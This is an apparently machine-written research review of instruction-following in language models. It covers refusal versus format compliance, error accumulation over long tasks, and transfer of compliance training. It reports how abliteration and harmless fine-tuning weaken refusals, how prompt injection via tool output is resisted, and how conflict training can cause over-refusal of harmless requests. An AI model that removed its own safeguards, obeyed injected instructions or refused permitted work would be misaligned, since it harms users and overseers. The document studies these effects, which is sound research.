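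No published study seems to have tested whether weakening refusal changes how well a model follows system rules. Refusals can rise after training on the instruction hierarchy, which suggests some connection between the two. The nearest evidence is a small experiment by Khindkar and Povarova, in which suppressing the features for harmful content left a model just as likely to refuse to reveal its system prompt.

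Weakening a model's refusals also affects its other behaviour. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared a Gemma 4 model and a Qwen3 model with altered copies that refuse much less. Given the same reports, each model predicted whether the shares of 60 Polish companies would rise or fall in the following week, for 21,600 predictions in total. The task is harmless, and the original models never refused it. The altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. Before collecting the data, Fafuła had registered the prediction that the altered models would be more optimistic.

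The models also rated their confidence from 0 to 1. The average rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. If refusal and confidence shared a component that worked the same way in every model, confidence should have moved in the same direction in both. But the fall in Gemma is tiny, and Fafuła's registered prediction that the altered models would make fewer decisions with very low confidence failed because there were almost none in any version.

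Format compliance hardly changed in the same experiment. All four models produced valid JSON every time. Qwen did as well as before on the other requirements Fafuła checked. The share of Gemma's answers with the requested two to four risks fell from 100% to 97%, and its answers became less specific about what would change its conclusions.

These shifts in mood and confidence might occur because refusal shares mechanisms with other judgements, or because any change to a model's weights can cause them. Fafuła compared each altered model only with its original, not with a copy that had received an unrelated change of similar size. The altered models also came from a single developer, whose exact procedure is not public.

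The side effects were larger in reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues weakened refusal in their four models and tested them on harmless problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Scores fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. They interpret this as a sign that refusal and general ability are partially entangled. Unfinished reasoning may also explain some of the loss, because the altered models more often failed to finish their reasoning on harmful prompts. If the same happened on the harmless tests, scores would fall even if refusal and general ability had no shared component.

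### Shared parts or a contest for the answer

The evidence favours the view that refusal and format compliance are separate processes. Separate processes should interfere mainly when they call for different answers, and GPT-5.5 could decline and keep to the format whenever the format left room for a refusal. If the two shared important components, weakening one should also harm the other when there is no conflict, but models with weakened refusal mostly kept their IFEval scores and their ability to produce valid JSON.

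Refusal and the format instruction cannot be competing only over the first word of the answer, though, because the letter instruction had already weakened Llama's refusal signal by layer 11. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that pushing three older models towards JSON made them refuse less, and changed both the opening words of their answers and their internal representations of harmful requests. A format requirement may therefore first make a request seem less harmful to the model, and later favour an opening that leaves no place for a refusal. The early effect requires some overlap between how a model represents the form of an answer and how it represents harm, but not a common mechanism for obeying instructions.

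## Following many instructions over many steps

A model that follows 95% of single instructions will break at least one of ten about 40% of the time, even if it follows each one as reliably as it would alone. This accumulation of errors explains much of the failure on long tasks, but models also become less likely to follow each instruction as the list or the task grows, sometimes because of their own earlier mistakes.

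### The independence baseline

Suppose a model follows each instruction with probability *p*, and failing one makes it neither more nor less likely to fail another. Then

P(the model follows all *n* instructions) = *pⁿ*

With *p* = 0.95 and ten instructions, this is about 0.60. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to find how many steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate *s*:

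*n* ≈ ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

A model would have an even chance of completing about 14 steps if its probability of success on each step, *p*, were 0.95, about 69 steps at 0.99, and about 693 at 0.999. Two models can therefore perform almost equally well on single instructions but very differently on long tasks, even if neither has a particular weakness with long tasks.

If measured success is above *pⁿ*, successes cluster in the same responses, perhaps because some prompts are easier. For example, if *p* is 1 on half the prompts and 0.9 on the other half, it still averages 0.95, but the model follows all ten instructions 67% of the time. Success below *pⁿ* suggests that following one instruction makes another harder to follow.

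*Odds Law* (2026) gives limits that hold whether or not failures are independent. For instructions with the same *p*, they are

1 − *n*(1 − *p*) ≤ P(all *n*) ≤ *p*

If *p* is 0.95 for each of ten instructions, a model will follow all ten between 50% and 95% of the time, depending on how much its failures overlap. If it follows all ten only 20% of the time, *p* must have fallen. Failures can accumulate over a longer list without any new weakness, but a fall in *p* means that the longer list has made each instruction harder to follow.

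### Ten instructions in one prompt

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) introduces two tests that keep the task the same and vary only the number of instructions. ManyIFEval adds one to ten compatible constraints to 216 writing tasks from IFEval. StyleMBPP adds one to six style rules, such as a maximum line length, to 500 Python problems. Both tests use programs to check whether the model followed each instruction.

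These are some of the ManyIFEval results, with baselines calculated from the published averages:

| Model | Follows one instruction alone | Follows each of ten | *p*¹⁰ from the rate alone | *p*¹⁰ from the rate among ten | Measured: follows all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 60% | 43% | 38% |
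| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |

Accumulation alone would bring GPT-4o down from 94% to 54%, and the fall in *p* from 94% to 85% accounts for nearly all of the remaining drop. Harada and colleagues made the same comparison more carefully for six models, multiplying each instruction's own success rate instead of using an average. When they used rates measured with one instruction at a time, their predictions for ten instructions were off by 34 percentage points on average, compared with only two when they used rates measured among ten instructions. Failures are therefore close to independent, and any separate weakness must lie in whatever lowers *p*.

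A logistic regression using only the number of instructions also predicted success to within about 10 percentage points, even for new combinations of instructions. It is useful for estimating how well a model will follow a long prompt, but it would fit about as well whatever caused the decline.

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o score almost the same on IFEval (84.1 and 84.3) and on single instructions, but when given ten instructions, GPT-4o follows each one much more often. This looks like a separate ability to keep following each instruction as the number of instructions grows. However, single-instruction scores near 95% may not show how easily each model follows an instruction, so one underlying skill could still explain both results.

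On StyleMBPP, GPT-4o followed all six rules 68% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 1%, the reverse of their order on ManyIFEval. Most of Claude's failure came from one rule. Claude kept lines within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when the other five were added. One of those five required a licence notice, and the long lines in the notice may have caused the drop. Claude's average success rate of 80% per rule would have predicted 26% for all six, so a reader who sees only averages can mistake one very difficult rule for a general failure to combine instructions.

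### Why each instruction becomes harder

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found a steeper fall in *p* with their own extension of IFEval. Llama-3.3-70B followed 88% of instructions when given two and 66% when given ten. They attribute part of the fall to soft conflicts, which are pairs of instructions that are hard but not impossible to satisfy together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any.

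Their average conflict score rose from 0.24 with two instructions to 2.03 with ten, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The score adds up the failures for every pair and divides by the number of instructions. Because ten instructions form many more pairs than two, the score would rise ninefold even if the average number of failures per pair stayed the same, and it actually rose about 8.5-fold. Each instruction in a longer list still has more others to conflict with, which could lower *p*. But the score also counts failures that occur only because one instruction is difficult.

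Llama could fix some of its failures. When it rewrote its answers to ten instructions five times and a model picked the best version, compliance rose from 66% to 70%. Compliance reached 75% when a perfect checker picked instead.

Results for newer models also need to be compared with the right baseline. *SciIF* (2026) describes a "coordination bottleneck" in scientific problems, where compliance by GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 falls steadily as the number of constraints rises from two to five. However, *pⁿ* predicts a smooth decline even without a bottleneck. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports the opposite, with success above the baseline for one to 11 constraints. The excess is largest, at 26 points, with a single constraint, when no interaction between constraints is possible. The paper concludes that the excess is an artifact of the base rates.

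Much longer lists provide better evidence of a limit. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes work by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who gave 20 models between 10 and 500 keywords to include. The strongest models held steady up to a threshold and then declined more sharply, a pattern that a constant *p* would not produce.

### Remembering and tracking instructions

In conversations, a model must also apply instructions from earlier messages. In November 2026, *ComplexIF* found that 14 current models met only 37.5% of individual constraints on average over many turns, and only the two Gemini models met more than half. Conversation does not fully explain the gap between this result and near-perfect IFEval scores, because models struggled with precise control of form even before they had to combine several constraints.

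Failures can also cluster within a conversation. In *CAPITU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese test whose instructions accumulate over three turns, GPT-5.2 passed 87% of first turns, 83% of second turns and 84% of third turns. If failures were independent, it would complete 61% of conversations without an error, but it completed 73%. An instruction from the first turn still applies in the third, so a model that can't follow it may fail several turns of the same conversation.

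*Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (Han, 2025) tests whether forgetting causes such failures, using MultiTurnInstruct, a set of about 1,100 conversations covering nine abilities. One task asks a model to repeat an earlier instruction. Another asks it to keep something secret, then to do a job, such as writing an email, that might reveal the secret. GPT models were better at remembering instructions than at keeping secrets. GPT-4o repeated earlier instructions perfectly in 61% of cases and mostly came close in the rest, yet its scores on five of the nine tasks fell as conversations grew longer.

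Across models, scores on several tasks that involved tracking changes were correlated with each other, but less so with scores on keeping secrets, respecting personal preferences and applying priorities. Han suggests that resolving conflicts is a different dimension of ability. The scoring may exaggerate the split for secrets, because a response passes if it doesn't contain the secret, so a model can pass simply because it has forgotten the secret.

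*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) separates memory from compliance more clearly by testing both in the same conversations. GPT-5.4 and Gemini Flash-Lite could state their constraints almost perfectly after every turn. Under prompts that put pressure on the models, Flash-Lite knew the constraints but broke them in 42% of runs at the first turn, 79% at the second and 87% at the fifth. For GPT-5.4, this rate never exceeded about 21%. Flash-Lite had not forgotten the constraints, and the jump at the second turn does not look like gradual accumulation either.

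Remembering a rule is also different from tracking the facts it applies to. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was strong at remembering constraints but weak at tracking changes, and it gave an old price after several revisions. Grok 4.5 had the best score for tracking changes, but its weakest area was remembering and applying constraints. In one case it remembered that the user had a cat and identified lilies as toxic to cats, but recommended other flowers that are also toxic to them. The two models' opposite results are close to a double dissociation, but Grok's mistake was in applying what it remembered, so the "memory" category doesn't measure memory alone.

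### Recovering from earlier mistakes

When each step builds on the last, one mistake can spoil everything after it. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *The SIFo Benchmark*, tested older models on sequences of two to six dependent instructions, such as a series of edits to the same text. Accuracy fell at every later step. GPT-4 reached the right final result in 92% of the mathematics sequences but only 43% of the text-editing ones. The later instructions weren't necessarily harder to follow, because a model could carry out the last edit correctly on a text it had already damaged.

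Sinha and colleagues removed this problem by scoring each step against the model's own previous result. In their deliberately simple task, the prompt paired words with numbers, each turn named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns fell too, so *p* was declining.

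The decline could have come from the conversation's growing length or from the model's own earlier errors. To separate these, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. With an error-free history, very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at that turn fell, even in those models. Since the team changed only the history, this is strong evidence that errors lead to more errors.

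Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a correct one, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. When asked for the whole sum in a single turn, two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, could add 2,176 and 432 numbers respectively with at least 80% accuracy. If errors were independent, the error rates would be about one in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude 4 Sonnet. The test also involves lookup and arithmetic, so it measures reliable execution rather than willingness or ability to follow a rule.

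Earlier mistakes also matter when a user reveals a task gradually. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete requests into pieces and gave 15 models one piece per turn. Performance was 39% lower on average than with the complete request. When the models received the same pieces together as a list, they kept 95% of their performance on the complete request, so the split had not removed important information.

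The models' scores near the top of ten repeated runs fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on it. Keeping a guess after the user has corrected it is a failure to follow instructions, but making the guess is not, because the user hasn't stated the requirement yet.

Laban and Hayashi also tried restating every piece of the request at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, compared with 93% when it had the complete request. The reminder closed only about half the gap, which suggests that losing track of what the user wanted was not the only problem. Earlier wrong answers could explain much of the rest. Reasoning models did no better here, perhaps because they built on their earlier answers, whereas the reasoning models in the addition task ignored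 theirs.

### Agents that reach the goal their own way

An agent can finish a task while ignoring instructions about how to do it. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on about 1,000 tasks, with and without skills, which are files that tell an agent how to do a certain kind of work. One skill, for example, requires a new command-line tool in place of an outdated one. A judge model scored each solution separately for reaching the goal and for following the skill's instructions.

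| Score out of 100, without → with the skill | Goal completion | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.3 → 97.5 | 59.8 → 88.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 90.3 → 97.2 | 51.2 → 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 → 96.5 | 56.5 → 79.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3 → 92.0 | 48.7 → 60.1 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 84.8 → 89.2 | 40.1 → 59.0 |

Kimi and GLM were nearly equal without the skill, but with it GLM followed the instructions far better. Kimi completed 92% of the goals, so the gap isn't due to an inability to do the tasks. Kimi may not have read the skill properly, since the agent was told that the skill was available but still had to use it.

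Even so, the models rank in almost the same order on both scores. When the skill is available, the rank correlation between the scores is about 0.96, calculated from the published table. Most models score very high on goal completion, so large differences in instruction-following correspond to small differences in goal completion.

In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests agents on several requests in a row, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. Its score was lowest on the first follow-up and then partly recovered. The judge couldn't see the tool results from earlier requests, which may have made correct answers that reused them look unsupported.

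A simpler test is to give an agent one rule that it must apply repeatedly. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude models to begin every function they wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". The rule was in a file that the agent reads at the start of a session, and no model wrote the comment when the rule was absent. In the main experiment, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compliance was between 60% and 68% whether the file had 25 lines or 500. Neither moving the rule within the file nor adding a second file that contradicted it made a detectable difference.

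Three of the five coding tasks produced about 16 functions per session, and compliance averaged about 62%. At that rate, *pⁿ* predicts almost no flawless sessions. The published totals imply that at least 674 of the 690 sessions on these tasks contained an omission, so accumulation is enough to explain why nearly all of them failed.

But *p* also fell during the sessions. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average, enough to reduce compliance from 70% to about 57% over ten functions. McMillan noticed this trend only after collecting the data, and it varied greatly between tasks. In sessions with an omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and compliance afterwards was 55%. Earlier omissions may have made later ones more likely, as in the addition task, or compliance in those sessions may have been lower from the start.

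When the agent built an analytics dashboard, compliance in component files fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% among the sixteenth to twenty-third. Forgetting alone does not explain this drop, because compliance in page and layout files stayed high throughout. The agent was still following the rule late in the session, but only in some of the places where it applied.

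## What else improves when one kind of compliance is trained

Training a model on one kind of instruction usually improves its compliance with similar instructions, and sometimes with different ones. For example, models that learn to keep a format rule when a user objects also become harder to talk into harmful answers. But few experiments include the comparison needed to show that this training caused the improvement. Some training also makes models refuse harmless requests.

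### Transfer as a test

Suppose a team trains a model on word limits and finds that it also obeys system rules more often. The word limits may have taught it something that system rules also require, or any further training might have had the same effect. To find out, the team needs a second copy of the model with an equal amount of training on something else:

transfer from A to B = (change in B after training on A) − (change in B after equal training on something unrelated)

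Comparing the result with the effect of training on unrelated data can change the conclusion about transfer. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, training on safety data lowered a model's IFEval score, but training on unrelated data lowered it by nearly as much. If the datasets were comparable, the transfer from safety data was only about −0.2 points.

### Answering almost anything after narrow training

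The best evidence that different kinds of instruction-following share a common core is still the study by Hewitt and colleagues, in which narrow training taught models to answer many kinds of requests. The figures below are win rates against a copy of the same model that received normal instruction tuning.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
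| Varied responses without their instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The OLMo results are the more convincing of the two because the model's developers did not deliberately include instruction data in its first phase of training. The chess games serve as a rough control. They had the same layout as the other datasets and were as numerous as the recipes, but they barely helped, so the gains don't come from just any training. However, the chess-trained models replied to almost everything with a chess game, which could have hidden an ability to answer.

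The base Llama with Hewitt and colleagues' three hand-written rules won 24.4% of comparisons, about the same as after training on school mathematics. Much of the apparent transfer from narrow training could therefore come from learning the basics of stopping in time and avoiding repetition.

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently confirmed the result for training on responses alone, using four newer models. Human raters found 84% of answers acceptable from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 90% from the 9-billion-parameter one. When the team added refusals to the training responses, again without the requests that had prompted them, the models refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on request-response pairs. The models therefore didn't need paired examples to tell which requests to refuse,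 but they did need refusals in the training data, since ordinary answers alone didn't teach them to refuse.

An and colleagues also found that models trained on responses alone met fewer of the specific requirements in an instruction, a limit that matters more for format compliance. On InFoBench, which breaks each instruction into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 69% of them after training on responses alone and 77% after normal instruction tuning. Gemma-2-9B met 74% and 79%, respectively. A lack of general competence doesn't explain Gemma's gap, because the version trained on responses alone did slightly better on average in tests of knowledge and reasoning. In one example, the prompt asked for keywords in brackets after each question, separated by semicolons. The Llama model trained on responses alone put them before each question and used commas.

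### From familiar constraints to new ones

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested whether format compliance carries over to new constraints. They created IFBench, whose constraints include keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions and making every *N*th word French. They trained on IFEval's 25 constraint types and 29 new ones that do not appear in IFBench, using reinforcement learning in which a program rewarded responses that met the constraints.

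| Model | IFEval (familiar types), before → after | IFBench (new types), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 → 74.5 | 16.7 → 44.6 |

The gains on new constraint types are large, but the new types in IFBench test many of the same skills as the training constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues designed the training constraints to teach skills that models lacked, such as copying, counting and formatting. The gains were also uneven, with Tülu's score rising from 7% to 48% on IFBench's word constraints but only from 45% to 53% on its counting constraints.

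Training did not transfer perfectly even within a single type of constraint. A model trained on one range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested on another, such as limits of 1 to 20, did worse than a model trained on the range used in the test. If a model had a general grasp of "at most *N* sentences", the range it was trained on should make little difference.

The team also left one category of IFEval constraints out of training at a time. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the overall score most, while leaving out those on capital letters or layout hardly changed it. Models may learn to handle capitals and layout from the other constraints. A simpler explanation is that Tülu had less to learn in those categories, because before this training it already met 83% of the capitals constraints and 94% of the layout ones, compared with 69% for length and 79%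 for keywords.

*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* gives a cleaner test, because it trains on the IFEval constraints alone. The method changes one constraint in a prompt and teaches the model to prefer answers that fit the version of the prompt it was given. This preference tuning raised the share of IFBench prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly from 22.5% to 36.4%, slightly more than training on IFBench's own training set did. Qwen2.5-7B improved less, from 26.5% to 32.0%. Both models also improved by about four points on FollowBench, which includes constraints on style and situation that a program can't check.

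The amount of training does not explain those gains. A simpler method that only contrasts passing and failing answers used the same number of training examples, yet it lowered both models' FollowBench scores by almost five points. How far compliance transfers therefore depends on how the examples are constructed. But every method compared used instruction-following data, so the study has no control trained on unrelated data.

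Reinforcement learning may also owe some of its success to abilities that models already have. *VerIF* (2025) gave two models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt and found that the share of prompts with at least one success was more than 20% higher than with a single attempt. Training can raise a score just by making those successful answers more common. Some of them may be luck, though, since a model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts.

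### Constraints and answer quality

Training on constraints can make answers worse in other ways. After Pyatkin and colleagues' training, Tülu's score on AlpacaEval, which uses a model to judge answers to everyday requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores in mathematics, knowledge and reasoning changed by less than three points. In one example, a model had to work out the best price for a flower shop's pots while using certain keywords, highlighting at least six sections and writing at least 972 words. It kept repeating the keywords in bold and never addressed the pricing problem.

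The team tried to fix this by also rewarding answers that a model of human preferences rated highly. Tülu's AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but its IFBench score was only 30, so it lost most of its gain on new constraints. That run stopped after 1,100 steps, and longer training might have preserved more of the gain.

The most extreme case is the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which the team trained on constraints without any instruction tuning first. It scored 87.8 on IFEval and 53.7 on IFBench, but 1.1 on AlpacaEval and 15.3 on school mathematics. The unusual prompt template used in its training may have lowered the last two scores. Still, a single ability to follow instructions seems unlikely to produce such uneven results.

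The reverse pattern appears in research on choosing training data. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) tested five ways of picking the best 10% of an instruction dataset. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on each selection from two datasets and compared the results with training on the full datasets. The small selections usually did better on knowledge tests and in judged comparisons. When Llama was trained on the 10% that their own method picked from one of the datasets, it scored 55.2 in mathematics, compared with 47.5 after full training, and the judge preferred its answers more often.

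None of this carried over to IFEval. Full training gave the highest IFEval score for both models on both datasets, beating the best selection by roughly one to six points. In the example above, Llama scored 48.8 after full training and 42.4 after training on the team's selection. Han and Huang conclude that instruction-following depends more on having enough varied data than on the quality of that data.

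That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. The full datasets were ten times as large, and each model went through its data three times, so full training also involved about ten times as many steps. Han and Huang used a random selection of equal size as a control in a medical experiment but not on IFEval. Without that control, a reader can't tell whether selecting for quality affected format compliance. The results do show that better-liked answers and higher knowledge scores can come with worse format compliance.

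### From format rules to system rules and safety

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed training models to prioritize higher-ranking instructions. They compared existing models to a computer that runs every program, even a stranger's, with full privileges. They trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels of authority, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

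Zheng and colleagues later ran the best-controlled experiment on transfer between kinds of compliance. They trained one copy of each model on their mixture of ordinary and conflicting prompts, and a second copy on a set of the same size without conflicts. Both copies reasoned before answering. The table gives the change in percentage points from the untrained model given the same prompts.

| Model and training | New constraints (IFBench) | System-user conflicts (IHEval) | Harmful requests answered |
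|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no conflicts | +10 | +8 | −12 |
| Qwen3-4B, with conflicts | +17 | +23 | −19 |
| Qwen3-8B, no conflicts | +4 | +8 | −6 |
| Qwen3-8B, with conflicts | +7 | +17 | −23 |
| Qwen3-14B, no conflicts | +11 | +5 | −9 |
| Qwen3-14B, with conflicts | +7 | +18 | −18 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, no conflicts | +11 | +2 | +6 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, with conflicts | +14 | +18 | −17 |

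Ordinary format training helped the models uphold system rules a little, but most of the improvement required examples of conflict. Training on conflicts seemed to help three of the four models learn format constraints, and it did not hinder the fourth. IFEval scores hardly changed for the Qwen models, which already scored above 86%, but rose from 57% to 74% for Phi.

The effect on harmful requests is striking because the training data contained nothing about safety. It depended on what was rewarded, not just on the extra training. When Zheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B random rewards on the same prompts, the model answered more harmful requests than before, and its score on conflicts fell by five points.

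OpenAI found a similar effect in a stronger model. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow deliberately easy rules, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN, while another model generated attacks to make it break them. The share of unsafe responses in a separate set of sensitive conversations fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. Resistance to malicious instructions planted in tool output rose from 44% to 100% on an internal test, but only from 88% to 91% on a public one. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat fell from 71% to 66%.

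In both studies' safety tests, the system prompt contained safety rules. The models had therefore learned to uphold system rules on a new subject, which is not quite the same as becoming better at refusing without a written rule. The gains also varied across the hierarchy. Zheng and colleagues' Qwen3-8B gained only five points on conflicts involving tools, which were absent from its training. GPT-5-Mini improved by 11 points on conflicts between system and user, but not at all on conflicts between system and developer, a separate role that OpenAI ranks between the system and the user.

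### When refusals spread too far

A model can pass many hierarchy tests by refusing whenever a request looks suspicious. Guo and colleagues guarded against this with training tasks that look forbidden but are harmless, such as revealing a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential. Training without these tasks raised the model's safety score from 95.7% to 97.4% but lowered its helpfulness in sensitive conversations from 77% to 61%.

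Zheng and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they trained Qwen3-14B on conflicting instructions without letting it reason first. With safety rules in the system prompt, the model answered almost no harmful requests, but only 13% of harmless ones. It could still follow instructions in general, scoring 88% on IHEval's conflict-free prompts. The version that reasoned during training answered 96% of the harmless requests.

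Training on format conflicts can thus make a model more likely to refuse requests in general, as though a single setting controlled how readily it complies. But a general rise in refusals can't fully explain the safety gains, because in the version that reasoned, answers to harmful requests fell by 18 points and answers to harmless ones by only two.

### Roles or shortcuts

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, object that such training may not teach models to tell who is speaking. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on Wallace and colleagues' method, then gave it system rules that called for refusing certain requests. They added an instruction to ignore those rules, either in the user's message or in the system prompt itself. A model that respects roles should refuse much more often when the instruction comes from the user. Fine-tuning made the model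 less sensitive to this difference. The tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the instruction was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt, compared with 100% and 74% for the original model.

Researchers trained Llama-3-8B to treat whatever a user wrote as material to work on, not as an instruction. Its resistance to one kind of attack rose from 10% to 90%. But when they swapped the contents of the system prompt and the user's message, its output stayed largely the same. The model had learned to carry out certain tasks, such as checking grammar, wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training fixed this but exposed another shortcut, obeying whatever came first. When a few general sentences preceded the real instruction in the system prompt, the model again failed to resist many attacks.

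This objection also applies to some later results. In Zheng and colleagues' training data, the checkable constraint is always in the system prompt, so a model could earn rewards by favouring format constraints, or the first instruction, without regard to rank. Neither shortcut easily explains the improvement on harmful requests, but learning to be wary of users who contradict earlier text might. Running Balp-Straffon and colleagues' same-channel control before and after training would show how much of the gain depends on rank.

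Models that handle two levels of authority well may not handle many. The best of 13 models in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) scored 42.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on some two-level tests. The paper treats handling many levels as a distinct capability, but the lower scores could also mean that the new test is harder.

### From one turn to several

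Compliance training transfers somewhat between single prompts and short conversations. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on single-turn conflicts, but its score on multi-turn conflicts rose from 41% to 85%. Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on conversations in which a follow-up message asks the model to rewrite its answer to meet a constraint. This raised its single-turn IFEval score by 7 points and its IFBench score by 3, while single-turn training raised them by 14 and 15. Neither study compared its results with those from an equal amount of unrelated training, and neither tested the long agent tasks in which compliance tends to decay.

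### How far each transfer reaches

| Training | Effect on something else | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Responses alone, or one narrow task | Broad gain in answering requests, less in meeting exact requirements | Chess games |
| Format constraints | Moderate, uneven gain on new constraints | Other instruction data of equal size |
| Format constraints without conflicts | Small gain in upholding system rules | Random rewards, in one model |
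| Format conflicts | Large gain in upholding written safety rules, with a risk of over-refusal | Equal training without conflicts |
| Single-turn conflicts | Large gain on multi-turn conflicts in one model | Untrained model only |
| Data selected for quality | No gain on IFEval | Ten times as much data |

Nearly all of this evidence comes from training models on format constraints and testing other kinds of compliance, because a program can easily reward a model for meeting format constraints. The reverse experiment would be to train a model to refuse harmful requests and test whether it keeps to word limits better than a copy given equal training in, say, mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues' data suggest that refusal training would not help, but they come from a single model and were not collected to answer that question.

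## Fine-tuning that damages some kinds of compliance and spares others

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data often makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. Training a model to reason about mathematics can make it worse at following word limits and other stated constraints. These results look like a double dissociation between refusal and format compliance, but they come from different models, and researchers have rarely tested both abilities in the same fine-tuned model.

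### Damage and fragility

If fine-tuning destroys refusal but spares format compliance, that is only weak evidence that they are separate capabilities, because refusal may just be more fragile. Suppose both rely on the same component, which has a strength of 10, and a model needs a strength of 8 to refuse a harmful request but only 4 to keep to a word limit. Fine-tuning that lowers the strength to 6 would stop the refusals, but the model would still keep to word limits.

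The fragility of refusal depends partly on when the model learned it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compares models that learned about safety during pretraining with models that learned it only during instruction tuning. Both groups resisted most harmful requests at first. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the first group became only marginally less safe, while some models in the second group became much less safe. A drop in refusal may therefore reflect a model's training history, whether or not refusal shares components with other capabilities.

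### Harmless data and fewer refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known demonstration that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. They fine-tuned two chat models for one pass over public datasets of ordinary requests and helpful answers, then used GPT-4 to judge the models' responses to harmful requests.

| Model and training data | Highly harmful responses, before → after |
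|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct (images) | 0% → 18.8% |

Alpaca and Dolly are instruction-following datasets. If following instructions and refusing harmful requests were one ability, training on these datasets should not weaken refusal. But they contain many examples of answering and none of declining a harmful request, so they may have strengthened a single tendency to comply with any request. Adding 250 examples of safe behaviour to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 lowered it no further.

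Fine-tuning also weakened some kinds of refusal more than others. In both models and with every harmless dataset, safety declined more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other subjects. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these subjects less thoroughly. If so, the difference would again be one of fragility.

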